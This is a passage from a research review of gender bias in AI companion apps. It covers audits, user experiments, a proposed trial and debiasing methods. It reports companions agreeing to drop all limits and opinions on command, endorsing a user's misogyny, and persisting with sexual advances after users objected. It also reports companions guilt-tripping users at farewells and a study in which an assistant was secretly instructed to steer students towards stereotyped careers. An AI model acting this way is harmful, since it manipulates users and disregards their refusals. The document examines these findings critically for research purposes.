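In 2026, Diverting Hate, an American non-profit that works against online radicalisation, tested female companions on Character.AI, Kindroid and CrushOn.AI for its report *The Partner Who Cannot Refuse*. The testers played four men they considered typical targets of the manosphere, a loose network of online communities hostile to feminism. One was lonely, one had been rejected, one wanted control and one held misogynistic beliefs. The testers sent 102 prompts, an average of 8.5 for each man on each app.

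| What the user did | CrushOn.AI | Character.AI | Kindroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said he was withdrawing from other people | Encouraged him and made the conversation sexual | Told him to rely on others, then promised to stay for ever | Encouraged him |
| Asked the companion to play a real woman who had rejected him | Played her and declared her love | Played her and said she was "maybe" wrong to reject him | Objected at first, then said she was wrong |
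| Told the companion to give up its opinions and limits | Agreed | Agreed | Resisted |
| Made hostile generalisations about women | Partly agreed | Disagreed | Disagreed |
| Presented the same views as hurt feelings | Took his side against his critics | Reassured him | Reassured him |

The request to give up all opinions and limits most directly tests the fear that users can turn a companion into a woman who never refuses. Two of the three companions accepted every instruction, while Kindroid's companion told the user that it was not his to own. The testers needed no technical tricks. In the two apps that complied, users could do in a few messages what might otherwise take a long written description.

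A companion that agrees to have no limits may still have some, though, because its reply is only dialogue and filters such as Character.AI's keep working regardless. The test shows that the character would play a woman without a will of her own, which is itself troubling, but it does not show that the user had removed the app's safeguards.

Diverting Hate reports no tests of male companions, so it is also unclear whether the companion's gender made any difference. A male companion might have agreed just as readily, or more so, given Grogan and colleagues' results for Llama 3. General sycophancy could also explain the replies. The test is therefore evidence about how compliant these apps are, not about gender bias.

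Based on the last scenario, Diverting Hate argues that companions resist misogyny when a user states it plainly but comfort him when he presents it as loneliness. This would fit Kumar and colleagues' finding that models object more to unfavourable stereotypes than to favourable ones, because in both cases the model reacts more to the tone than to the belief. The evidence here is weaker, however, since the user always made his hostile claims before he spoke of his feelings, and the companions may have softened simply because the conversation had gone on longer.

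Some of the softer replies are also defensible. When the user claimed that women are incapable of loyalty, Character.AI's companion told him that feeling hurt did not make him a misogynist. That is true, and a good therapist might say something similar, but the reply did not challenge his claim about women. CrushOn.AI's companion went much further and told him that his critics were afraid of the facts. Diverting Hate treats both replies as a collapse of resistance, but only CrushOn.AI's endorses his belief.

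The post does not mention repeating the test, and the same script could produce a different answer the next day. Another Character.AI character, such as a gruff detective, might also have refused what this companion accepted. Diverting Hate, which campaigns on the issue, selected the quotations itself. Its test is good evidence that popular apps can respond in these ways, but it does not show how often they do.

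### Companions that ignore a refusal

Many Replika users have complained that the companion would not accept a refusal, whereas the worry in Diverting Hate's conversations was that the companion could not refuse. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English reviews of Replika from Google's app store, dated September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 that software rated as negative. GPT-3.5 Turbo then picked out 1,040 that seemed to report unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot. The researchers read these and rejected 240 as mistakes, leaving 800.

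About two-fifths of the 800 reviews gave too little detail to classify further. The most common specific complaint, in 177 reviews, was that the companion persisted after the user had objected. In 106 reviews, users said it had sent sexual pictures or asked them for photographs. In 93, users described sexual advances that led to an offer of a paid subscription, and some users compared the companion to a prostitute. A review could contain several of these complaints.

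In 85 reviews, users had tried the app's controls without success. They had told the companion to stop, downvoted its messages or chosen a relationship that should have ruled out sex. One user picked "brother" to avoid advances but still received them. Others had paid for the romantic setting and still found the companion more sexual than they wanted.

The 800 reviews are about 0.5 per cent of those collected. That figure doesn't measure how many users experienced harassment, because most users never write a review and angry ones are more likely to. The filtering could also have missed cases. The researchers removed 51,730 reviews for length, including long ones that might have contained the most detail. The software might also have rated a review as positive if the user liked the app overall but disliked its advances.

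Complaints rose sharply around September 2022, when Replika's companions began to send selfies, and peaked at 2.97 per cent of a month's reviews. The paper dates the peak to December 2023, but its data end before then and its timeline points to December 2022. Complaints fell after the company restricted erotic role-play in early 2023. Press coverage may have affected what people wrote about, but the pattern suggests that the company's decisions strongly influenced how its companions behaved.

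One of those decisions treated women and men differently. According to a user-compiled log of updates that Namvarpour and colleagues cite, female companions could send erotic selfies three months before male companions could. This is a clearer case of gender bias than most of the audits provide, because access to the same feature depended on the companion's gender. The designers had evidently assumed that users would want such pictures mainly from women.

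A female companion that makes advances and ignores objections can be stereotyped even though she isn't passive. A girlfriend who agrees to everything and one who constantly offers sex both fit the idea that women exist for men's pleasure. Both also suit a company that wants users to keep using the app and spend money on it. Most reviewers didn't mention the companion's gender or their own, so the reviews can't be used to determine how often the companion was female. Several reviewers referred to their boyfriends, so the users who received these advances were not all straight men.

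These complaints concern old software. For much of the period, Replika used versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, along with scripted replies. Rauh and colleagues recorded no erotica when they tested the app in November 2025. Their short test, by a new user, can't rule out sexual advances later in a relationship, but Replika's behavior in 2022 is a poor guide to how it behaves today.

### Abuse and platform design

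In *Invisible No More*, McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) classify both kinds of behaviour as violence against women and girls. The report, published in March, relies mainly on existing research and companies' public documents, so it is not an audit in the same sense. The researchers also interviewed 15 specialists in technology, regulation and violence against women, and discussed a draft with a wider group at a workshop. They lacked the time and money to interview victims safely, so they spoke to organisations that support them.

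The report divides chatbot-related abuse into four types according to what the chatbot does:

- **Driven:** the chatbot starts the abuse, for instance by making sexual advances that the user does not want.
- **Enabled:** the chatbot helps a user to abuse someone else, for instance by advising a stalker.
- **Simulated:** the chatbot acts out abuse with the user in a role-play.
- **Normalising:** the chatbot excuses abuse, trivialises it or agrees with contempt for women.

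The types can overlap. A companion that proposes an abusive role-play unprompted both starts the abuse and simulates it. The distinction is useful because each type has a different victim. When a chatbot advises a stalker, a real woman is in danger. In a role-play, the only person involved may be a willing user, and the harm depends on whether the scene changes how the user later thinks or behaves. McGlynn and colleagues believe that such scenes can desensitise people and serve as rehearsals, but their report does not test this.

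Unwanted advances by a companion fit the heading least well. Partly because most users of companion apps are men, McGlynn and colleagues infer that the typical case is a female companion harassing a male user. They argue that the harassment is still gendered because the companion plays a woman who is endlessly attentive and sexually available. That is a reasonable account of the stereotype, but the person harassed is then a man, and including him stretches the usual meaning of "violence against women". The researchers partly accept this by also using the broader term "gender-based violence". They also cite a study by Pan and Mou of women harassed by male Replika companions.

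Of the 2,345 studies that matched McGlynn and colleagues' search terms, only 16 dealt with chatbots and violence against women, even on a generous reading. Twelve were academic studies, of which five were peer-reviewed, six were about Replika and nine used data from 2023 or earlier. Only one explicitly described the behaviour as violence against women. McGlynn and colleagues call this "epistemic invisibility", meaning that researchers overlook a harm because they have no concept for it. But they found so few studies partly because they excluded work on general gender bias and on users who abuse chatbots.

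The report's main claim is that much of this abuse comes from how companies design and govern their products, not just from users who misuse them. Agreeing with a harmful remark is a fault in an ordinary chatbot, but in a companion it looks like affection, so the company may not notice anything wrong. On platforms where users write the characters, they can build an abusive relationship into a character's description before the conversation starts. One such site, Chub AI, lists forms of sexual violence among its standard categories.

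Safeguards often check single messages, but controlling behaviour builds up over many. A companion that asks once where the user has been is unremarkable, but one that asks every evening and sulks at the answer is behaving like a jealous partner. McGlynn and colleagues also found that Replika's published safety system has no category for a user who is uncomfortable or wants to stop. It sorts messages only into safe, unsafe, romantic, insult and self-harm. This would help explain why a companion might carry on after a refusal, although the documents may describe a later version of the app than the one in the complaints.

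The companies' rules mostly concern what users may do. Character.AI prohibits sexual harassment and grooming, but McGlynn and colleagues found no public document that governs what the model itself may do in an abusive role-play. The researchers acknowledge that public documents are incomplete evidence because companies keep some of their safeguards secret. The documents therefore cannot fully support the claim that abuse is "in the DNA" of some chatbots.

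A Harvard Business School study that McGlynn and colleagues cite provides better evidence for the influence of design. It examined 1,200 farewells on six companion apps and found emotional manipulation, such as guilt or pleading, in 37 per cent of the replies. One of the six, a well-being app called Flourish, never responded in this way, which shows that companies can build companions without this behaviour.

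## What studies of users show about effects

A companion can repeat stereotypes without changing its users' minds, so researchers have to study the users to find out whether it affects them. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots or labels, because any consistent difference between the groups must then come from what the researchers changed. Most of these experiments are short and do not involve companions. Surveys and interviews do cover companion users, but they cannot separate a companion's influence from what its users were like beforehand.

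### Games with partners labelled female or male

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, tested whether people treat an AI differently when it has a gender. In July 2023 they had 402 adults in the United Kingdom play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Players earned points worth money. Each got 70 if both cooperated and 30 if both defected, while a player who defected when the other cooperated got 100.

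After two introductory rounds, participants played eight more, each with a new partner. A label described the partner as a human or an AI bot, and as female, male, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. The partners were not real, and software chose their moves at random. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

| Partner's label | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
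| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |

Players also guessed what each partner would do, which helps distinguish exploitation (defecting while expecting the partner to cooperate) from possible distrust (defecting while expecting the partner to defect). Exploitation accounted for 48.6 per cent of defections against female partners and 18.4 per cent of those against male partners. It also made up a larger share of defections against AI (40.6 per cent) than against humans (29.5 per cent).

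The paper's summary states that people exploited "female" AI and distrusted "male" AI more than humans with the same labels. The detailed results support only the exploitation claim. Exploitation was most common against female AI, but distrust of male humans was more common than distrust of male AI. *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI*, a press release from LMU Munich, one of the universities involved, accordingly describes the two levels of distrust as comparable.

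Combining the published percentages also shows how often players exploited a partner they expected to cooperate. These figures cover human and AI partners together.

| | Female partners | Male partners |
|---|---|---|
| Player expected cooperation | 73% of rounds | 40% of rounds |
| Player expected cooperation but defected | 20% of rounds | 11% of rounds |
| Share of expected cooperators exploited | 28% | 28% |

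Players were therefore no more willing to take advantage of a cooperative woman than of a cooperative man. They exploited female partners nearly twice as often because they expected women to cooperate more. This expectation is widespread. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, people guessed that women would cooperate 63.9 per cent of the time in the same game and men 44.2 per cent. Bazazi and colleagues consider the expectation justified, although they also cite a review of 272 studies that found no significant overall difference between the sexes. Whether or not it is accurate, this flattering stereotype can cost women money when partners exploit them.

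Everyone in the experiment saw all the labels in quick succession, so some players may have suspected that it was about gender. The main significance tests compared the results with simulations in which players' moves were unrelated to their guesses, so they did not directly test whether people exploited female AI more than female humans. The results may also differ outside Britain. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that Americans cooperated less with AI than with humans (36 against 49 per cent), while people in Japan treated the two almost alike.

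The experiment shows that people apply their beliefs about women and men to machines. Its main limitation as evidence about companions is that it didn't test whether dealing with a "female" machine changes how people treat women. When Bazazi and colleagues published the study in *iScience* in December 2025, co-author Jurgis Karpus said in Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* that human-like features risk "transferring and reinforcing" existing biases, but the study provides evidence only of the transfer.

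### Stories and career plans written with AI

Two experiments tested whether people reproduce a model's stereotypes when they write with its help. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024), presented at the CHI conference in 2026, 414 people continued seven short stories on their phones. Of these, 74 had no help, and the other 340 saw up to three next-word suggestions from Llama 2 7B, as on an ordinary phone keyboard. The researchers told the model to follow a stereotype in some stories, for instance by making a doctor a man, and to contradict it in others.

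The table gives the number of male characters for every female one in three of the stories.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Counter-stereotyped suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

Stereotyped suggestions made no statistically significant difference compared with no suggestions. They could still have had an effect, because the group without suggestions was so small that a few more female presidents would have changed its gender ratio considerably. But people writing alone already made most of these characters men, so the model had little room to increase the share of men.

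Suggestions that contradicted the stereotype had a clearer effect, making writers more likely to create a female detective (d = 0.59). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Men still outnumbered women in all three stories, partly because writers were less willing to accept a suggested word that made the detective a woman than one that made the detective a man (d = 0.48). Effects on characters' personality traits, such as trustworthiness and likeability, were weaker and less consistent.

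Baumler and Daumé estimate the practical effect of this resistance for detectives, 26.3 per cent of whom are women in the United States. If a model suggested a female detective at that rate, only about 17.7 per cent of the detectives in the finished stories would be women. To reach 26.3 per cent, the model would have to suggest a woman 52.2 per cent of the time. The estimate assumes that the effect increases linearly between the two extremes the researchers tested.

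In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect when the assistant could do more than suggest single words. They gave 123 students at Brac University in Bangladesh a short biography of a fictional student and asked for a career plan of at least 200 words. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some participants wrote alone, some used Llama 3.3 70B with neutral instructions, and others used the same model with secret instructions to steer women and men towards stereotypical jobs.

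Software then classified each sentence as agentic or communal, the same contrast Muthukumarana and colleagues measured in bedtime stories. A plan's agency score is the share of its sentences classified as agentic.

| | No AI | Neutral assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency score, plans for men | 0.750 | 0.676 | 0.723 |
| Agency score, plans for women | 0.632 | 0.644 | 0.481 |
| Gap between men and women | 0.117 | 0.032 | 0.242 |
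| Effect size of the gap (d) | 0.66 | 0.22 | 1.51 |
| Plans recommending a stereotypical job | 45% | 39% | 71% |

The biased assistant roughly doubled the gap that existed without AI, almost entirely by making the plans for women less agentic. It also significantly raised the share of stereotypical jobs. None of the 42 students who used it reported noticing anything unusual, and they rated their assistant's influence on them slightly lower than users of the neutral assistant rated theirs.

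Hossain and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they suggest that students can "unknowingly internalize" stereotypes in this way. The students wrote the final text, but they may have copied or paraphrased the assistant's sentences without coming to believe them. A second career plan, written later and without help, would have been a better test. The suggestion that a neutral assistant may reduce stereotyping is also weakly supported. The share of stereotypical jobs did not differ significantly between the neutral assistant and no AI, and the agency gap was smaller mainly because plans for men became less agentic.

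The biased assistant's instructions were deliberately extreme, so the experiment shows what can happen rather than what ordinary chatbots do. Still, a companion's system prompt is just as hidden from everyone except its author. Hossain and colleagues say that Baumler and Daumé showed biased suggestions increase stereotyped writing, but that study found no significant increase. The most likely reasons the two studies' results differ are that a conversation can supply whole arguments and that the career plans were less stereotyped to begin with.

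### Belief in a chatbot's claims

The experiments that come closest to measuring beliefs are in *Stereo-Typing* (Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2025), in which 990 people used a chatbot that endorsed the false stereotype that men are better than women at mathematics. Some of them saw an animation that made the chatbot look as if it were typing its answers. Women who saw the animation believed the stereotype more than women who didn't, apparently because it made the chatbot seem more human.

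*Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes* reports four experiments with 2,774 American adults. Politically conservative women judged a gender stereotype about mathematics to be more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features. They also saw the lifelike chatbot as more trustworthy and more like a being with a mind. Liberal women and conservative men did not show this effect, but the last experiment found a similar indirect influence on liberal women for a different gender stereotype.

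The chatbot endorsed the stereotype whether or not it seemed lifelike, so these experiments measure how much a human manner adds to a stereotype's credibility, not how much the stereotype changes people's minds. The results are still relevant to companions, which companies design to seem human. They also suggest that critics should worry about women's attitudes as well as men's, since the people who became more credulous were women and the stereotype was about women.

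### The gender people hear in a chatbot

People often assign a gender to a chatbot that wasn't given one. *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021) found that users tended to do this with voice assistants, whatever the designers claimed. They mostly called assistants with women's names "she", even when a male voice was available. They more often used "it" for Google Assistant, which has no human name but has a female voice by default.

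*ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (Wong and Kim, 2023) suggests that users may perceive a text chatbot as male by default. Bazazi and colleagues note that this perception can reverse when people see the chatbot's supposedly feminine abilities, such as emotional support. Because companions mostly provide emotional support, users may perceive a companion with no stated gender as female.

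Japanese has several words for "I" with different social associations, and *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) found that changing which one ChatGPT used changed the gender people perceived it to have. One supposedly neutral form, *watashi* written in kanji, seemed somewhat feminine, possibly because it sounds polite.

*A Cracked Mirror*, the experiment in which models perform different degrees of masculinity and femininity, covered 5,264 three-minute conversations with 1,060 American adults in October 2026. Models told to seem neither masculine nor feminine received an average rating of 2.73 on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint. Women rated these conversations as a little more masculine than men did. Models told to seem very masculine or very feminine came across as more moderate than instructed.

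Participants' explanations show that they used stereotypes to make these judgements but did not always accept them. One rated a model instructed to be "very feminine" as slightly masculine because of its knowledge of mixed martial arts, like "my husband or brother". Another treated football as a masculine subject, then remembered that she had watched a match herself the day before. Some people found the feminine style warm, while others found its pet names annoying or infantilising.

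*A Cracked Mirror* also cites *Is ChatGPT Gender-Neutral?*, a 2026 study by Steeds, Seaborn and colleagues. The study found that people link gendered traits to ChatGPT's abilities even though nothing explicitly marks it as male or female. According to its subtitle, this "implicit stereotyping" persists over time and with experience.

Gender may also add to a companion's appeal. Ashley Martin and Malia Mason found that giving technology a gender increased both stereotyping and people's attachment to it, according to *New psychology research finds people feel more attached to gendered technology* (Staloch, 2022). A company that wants users to feel attached to its product thus has a commercial reason to give it a gender.

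### What companion users report

Interviews give a better picture of life with a companion than any of these experiments. Lai and Cheon interviewed users of Soul's AI boyfriend, aged 19 to 38, and analysed his public posts. Lai also kept a diary of her own conversations with him. The users were first attracted to him because he was always available and did not judge them.

The AI boyfriend declared his love almost at once and used pet names from the first or second exchange, which Lai and Cheon call "fast-food intimacy". Many of the women found this insincere and culturally inappropriate because they expected a relationship to develop gradually. They also kept reminding him, rephrasing and lowering their expectations of him. Lai and Cheon call this "repair work" and argue that it leaves women with the emotional labour traditionally expected of them.

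Many of the women in these interviews judged the AI by the standards they already had for men, and it fell short. The interviews do not support the simple claim that companions teach people to expect instant, effortless love. But 16 people who agreed to talk about their experience cannot represent millions of users, and a single set of interviews cannot show whether the participants' expectations changed.

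Claims that companions change what people expect of a partner often rest on surveys of what attracts people to companions. Maria Kuznetsova, a human rights specialist and fellow at Harvard Kennedy School's Carr Center, argues in a commentary that a partner who always adapts discourages compromise. She cites a survey in which 41 per cent of respondents liked being able to design an ideal partner, and another figure of 42 per cent who agreed that AIs are easier to talk to than people. These answers don't show that companions changed anyone's expectations, since respondents may have wanted an easy, made-to-order partner all along. Neither question measures attitudes to women.

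The experiments on sycophancy described earlier bear more directly on the claim that using a companion changes what men expect of women. People who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering chatbot became less willing to apologise, which is evidence that an agreeable AI can affect how people intend to behave in a relationship. But the chatbot was not a companion, and the experiments measured only immediate effects and did not cover attitudes to women. None of this research shows that using a companion has the claimed effect.

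### The rehearsal argument and the replies

Vallor warns that men who get used to giving orders to submissive girlfriend personas will carry the habit over to women. Kuznetsova adds that users may practise ignoring a refusal, because an AI "by design, can never say no". The quote is too sweeping, because some companions do object, but in Diverting Hate's scripted conversations others gave up their limits when asked.

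The argument that controlling or abusing personas leads users to treat people the same way depends on three claims: some users do control or abuse personas, doing so strengthens a habit, and the habit extends to people. There is good evidence that some people abuse chatbots, but the evidence for the other two claims is indirect at best. Bazazi and colleagues' game suggests that people apply some of the same expectations to humans and machines, which makes it more plausible that the habit would extend to people. But players also exploited AI more readily than humans, so they did not treat the two the same.

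Many users can probably keep fantasy separate from real life. They can enjoy ordering a character about while knowing that a real partner has rights, just as people enjoy murder mysteries without becoming more tolerant of murder. This argument is less convincing for someone who thinks of the companion as an actual partner, talks to her every day and has few other relationships to compare her with.

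Another reply is that the companion may attract men who already want control, without making anyone more controlling. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 men hold hostile views of women, and that 100 of them choose a submissive girlfriend persona, as do 100 of the other 800. Half of the persona's users would then be hostile, compared with 12.5 per cent of non-users (100 of 800). In a survey, users would be four times as likely as non-users to be hostile, even though the persona had changed nobody's views.

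Selection and influence can both occur. If men with hostile views choose compliant personas, those personas could also reinforce their views more easily than other men's. Surveying the same people repeatedly would help show whether the hostility or the interest in a companion came first, although something else, such as a painful break-up, could still cause both.

A more optimistic view is that users can rehearse good habits too. Kieserman and colleagues found that some Character.AI users replay frightening situations in safety. A shy person might practise starting a conversation, and someone who finds it hard to refuse might practise saying no. This benefit depends on practice with a persona carrying over to real life, so anyone who defends companions on this basis cannot also claim that fantasy always stays separate. Critics are similarly inconsistent if they believe that only bad habits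 carry over.

Many popular characters on Character.AI are dominant men, and the user often plays the weaker part. A less familiar implication of the rehearsal argument is that these users are practising how to give in to a jealous or controlling partner. It is uncertain whether they learn from the story to tolerate such a man or to recognise him, just as the effect of the submissive girlfriend is uncertain.

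### The comparison with pornography and video games

Kuznetsova compares AI girlfriends to "pornography on steroids" and states as fact that internet pornography has increased sexual violence, but gives no data. The research is less clear. A 2010 review by Hald, Malamuth and Yuen combined non-experimental studies and found that men who used more pornography were more likely to hold attitudes that support violence against women, especially if the pornography was violent. Such studies can't show whether pornography led to these attitudes or men who already held them watched more of it.

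Video games offer a comparison because players act instead of just watching. In *Sexist Games = Sexist Gamers?* (2015), Breuer and colleagues followed 824 German players for three years and found no link between sexist attitudes and how much people played or what kinds of games they chose. This is some evidence against the idea that regular exposure to sexist characters makes people sexist. The researchers did not measure the content of each game, so particular games could still have an effect.

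Neither comparison can settle the question, because pornography does not respond to what the user says, and most games do not present a character as the user's own partner. The older research is more useful as a guide to method. It shows why a correlation is not enough to establish an effect, and why researchers should record what content people use as well as for how long. It also shows why they should look separately at people who already hold hostile views, since an average across all users could hide a substantial effect on a few.

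### A trial that could test the argument

The best test would assign people at random to different companions and measure how they think about and treat women before and afterwards. It would need to run for several months, much longer than a laboratory session, because the rehearsal argument is about habits. *Exploring Gender Biases in Language Patterns of Human-Conversational Agent Conversations* (2024) describes a plan for a smaller experiment. Participants would work with an agent that either fits a stereotype, such as a female personal assistant, or contradicts it, such as a female technical expert, and the researcher would look for changes in their attitudes and behaviour. A 2026 study by Steeds, Claudy and colleagues examined a related question, whether gendered voice agents affect people's stereotypes.

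Researchers could recruit adults who want a companion but have not yet used one. In one comparison, the companion would be a friend, and researchers would randomly assign its gender, female or male. Randomly assigning a romantic partner's gender would work badly, since a straight man given a boyfriend would probably stop using the app. In another comparison, everyone would get a romantic partner of the gender they preferred. Half could rewrite the character, and the rest would have a fixed character who sometimes disagreed or refused. As a baseline, another group would use the same model without a persona for the same amount of time.

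Attitudes are easier to measure than conduct. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, a standard questionnaire, scores hostile and benevolent sexism separately, so it could detect whether a user had become more protective of women without becoming more hostile. To measure conduct, researchers could have participants play the Prisoner's Dilemma with real women and men, or negotiate with someone who turns down a request. They could also ask for reports on a participant's behaviour from partners or friends who did not know which companion he had. They would repeat the measurements several months after participants no longer had the companion to see whether any change lasted.

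Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

people. A small effect of 0.2 requires about 390 people in each group, and an effect of 0.1 requires nearly 1,600. With five groups and an effect of 0.2, the trial needs about 1,960 people to finish, so it would have to start with 2,800 if 30 per cent dropped out. Groups of 20, like those in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9. Researchers should also compare everyone in the groups to which they were first assigned, because the people who stay with a compliant companion may be the ones who most enjoy being obeyed.

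Telling participants to abuse a companion would be unethical, but researchers can randomise what the app allows and record, with consent, what people choose to do. The competing explanations would predict different results in such a study.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Rehearsal | People who can rewrite a romantic partner become more controlling towards real people than those with a fixed partner |
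| Separate fantasy | Some people control their companions, but their attitudes and conduct towards real people do not change |
| Selection | Attitudes at the start predict who creates a submissive persona, but the groups do not differ at the end |
| Useful practice | Some users become more confident or better at setting limits with real people |

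## Trials of remedies in models, products and law

Developers can try to reduce the stereotypes in a model without first establishing how they affect users. Researchers have tested four main kinds of correction: an instruction in the prompt, further training on better examples, preference tuning against stereotyped answers, and direct changes to the model's internal activity. Most trials used small open models and short questions, so they show more about how the methods work than about how much the methods would improve a commercial companion.

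### Several methods on one model

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, compared remedies on Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. They told the model to be fair and avoid stereotypes, or had it write several answers and check each one for bias. They also fine-tuned it, which means training it further, on questions from BBQ, the multiple-choice test in which the right answer is often that nobody can tell. Their own method, called steering, changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally:

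1. The researchers give the model 300 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair differ only in the answer at the end, which is more stereotyped in one than in the other.
2. They subtract the activations for one prompt from those for the other.
3. They find the main direction in which these differences point, called the steering vector.
4. While the model answers new questions, they add a multiple of this vector to its activations.

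The table gives the results for gender, along with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam used to check the model's other abilities. CLEAR-Bias uses prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | BBQ | StereoSet | CLEAR-Bias | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 53.0 | 58.2 | 61.9 | 50.7 |
| Instruction | 56.3 | 54.8 | 76.7 | 34.4 |
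| Checking its own answers | 55.2 | Not applicable | 63.3 | 41.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 59.5 | 72.6 | 63.3 | 27.3 |
| Steering | 67.0 | 62.5 | 77.6 | 46.8 |

Steering did best on two of the three bias tests and did the least damage to general knowledge. Fine-tuning did best on StereoSet, but the model's exam score fell almost to 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Siddique and colleagues think the model had learned the BBQ questions too closely. Later trials suggest that fine-tuning can do less damage than it did here and that steering can do more.

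### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction in the prompt is the easiest remedy to apply, and sometimes the only one available to a company that pays to use another company's model. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested several instructions on pronoun puzzles from WinoBias. For each of 40 occupations, they compared how often a model chose it when the sentence contained a male pronoun and when it contained a female one. In Llama 3 8B, the average difference was 27.8 percentage points.

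A plain instruction to avoid bias reduced the gap to 25.8 points, and asking the model to reconsider its answer raised it to 29.6. Another method had the model answer first with neutral placeholders in place of the gendered words, then again with the original words. This cut the gap to 5.7 points, but accuracy fell from 94.9 to 90.3 per cent. But in Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B, the same method left the pattern of bias across occupations almost unchanged. A companion company would therefore have to test an instruction on its own model.

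### Better examples and preferences

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on more than 12,000 examples from five datasets about bias. They then had it continue sentences such as "My friend is a nurse" and scored each occupation as

bias = (F − M) / (F + M + N)

where F, M and N are the numbers of female, male and neutral continuations. The score for "electrician" moved from −0.90, which is almost always male, to −0.17. General knowledge hardly changed (50.1 per cent before and 50.6 after), and the score for following instructions fell only from 44.5 to 43.1.

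The improvement carried over to reading exercises for learners of English, where a measure of how far occupations differed by gender fell from 0.28 to 0.08, but not to bedtime stories, the task closest to what companions do. The formula also gives zero to a model that never mentions gender, and the tuned model wrote more neutral text. Neutral writing is not always balanced, as Finkley and colleagues' animal stories showed.

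Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, applied a common form of preference tuning, Direct Preference Optimization, to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They turned 3,847 BBQ questions about gender into 7,694 pairs of answers. For a question about which of two teachers is good, with no information about either, "Not answerable" was the preferred answer and "The female teacher" the rejected one. Training reduces the quantity

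loss = −ln σ(β × {ln[π(c)/π₀(c)] − ln[π(r)/π₀(r)]})

Here c is the preferred answer and r the rejected one, π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the same probability before tuning. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, controls how strongly changes in these probabilities affect the loss. Before tuning, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the loss falls to 0.63.

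Across all the questions, accuracy improved for most kinds of bias. But on questions without enough information to answer, all three models became significantly less accurate about physical appearance, and accuracy about sexual orientation and disability also declined. The correct answer to these questions is that nobody can tell, so the models were guessing more often. A company that tuned only against sexism could therefore make its companions more likely to make unfounded assumptions based on people's looks.

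An older trial, *GenderAlign* (2024), shows the benefit more clearly. Human raters gave Llama 2 13B an average score of 1.64 before tuning, 2.01 after tuning for general harmlessness, and 2.35 after tuning on a dataset about gender. Among the smaller 7B versions, the model tuned for general harmlessness was more accurate on the BBQ bias benchmark than the one tuned on gender, but showed more gender bias. This can happen when a model makes fewer mistakes but a larger share of them follow the stereotype.

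### Stereotypes that survive tuning

Bouchouchi and colleagues also used projection, the method Lee and Joseph used on greetings, to measure how far each occupation lay towards the female or male end of a gender direction in the models' activations. Before tuning, "nurse" and "librarian" lay towards the female end and "electrician" towards the male end. Tuning brought these occupations only slightly closer together.

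This is possible because tuning rewards a model for what it writes. It can learn to write "they" after "nurse" in a short exercise but still associate nurses with women, and may use that association again in a story. When the researchers removed the gender direction from the untuned model's activations, the difference between occupations fell from 0.44 to 0.08, which is good evidence that the association had affected the model's writing.

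Other studies find that the associations persist. Sivakumar and colleagues compared Mistral 7B before and after its developers taught it to follow instructions. Its average gap between pronouns fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points, but the ranking of occupations barely changed (correlation 0.99). In *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, Hafner describes tests of 16 models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, and calls the fixes for sexism "surface-level". All the models treated gender as binary and tied to biology, and the larger ones did so more strongly.

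A model needs to know that most nurses are women to answer questions about the nursing workforce, so a hidden association is not always a fault. The association becomes a problem when the model uses it to fill in details that a user left out.

### Refusals and overshoot

A bias score can fall because a model answers fewer questions. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, show that BBQ's score for questions without enough information is

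score = r × (2p − 1)

where r is the share of questions on which the model names somebody, and p is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. A model that never names anybody scores zero, whatever it would have chosen.

When the researchers steered Qwen2.5 7B, its bias score on gender questions fell from 0.078 to 0.006, and the share of questions it answered (r) fell from 0.606 to 0.359. The score's formula implies that the share of those answers that were stereotyped (p) fell from about 56 to 51 per cent. If only r had changed, the score would have fallen to 0.046, so a little under half of the apparent improvement came from the model answering less often.

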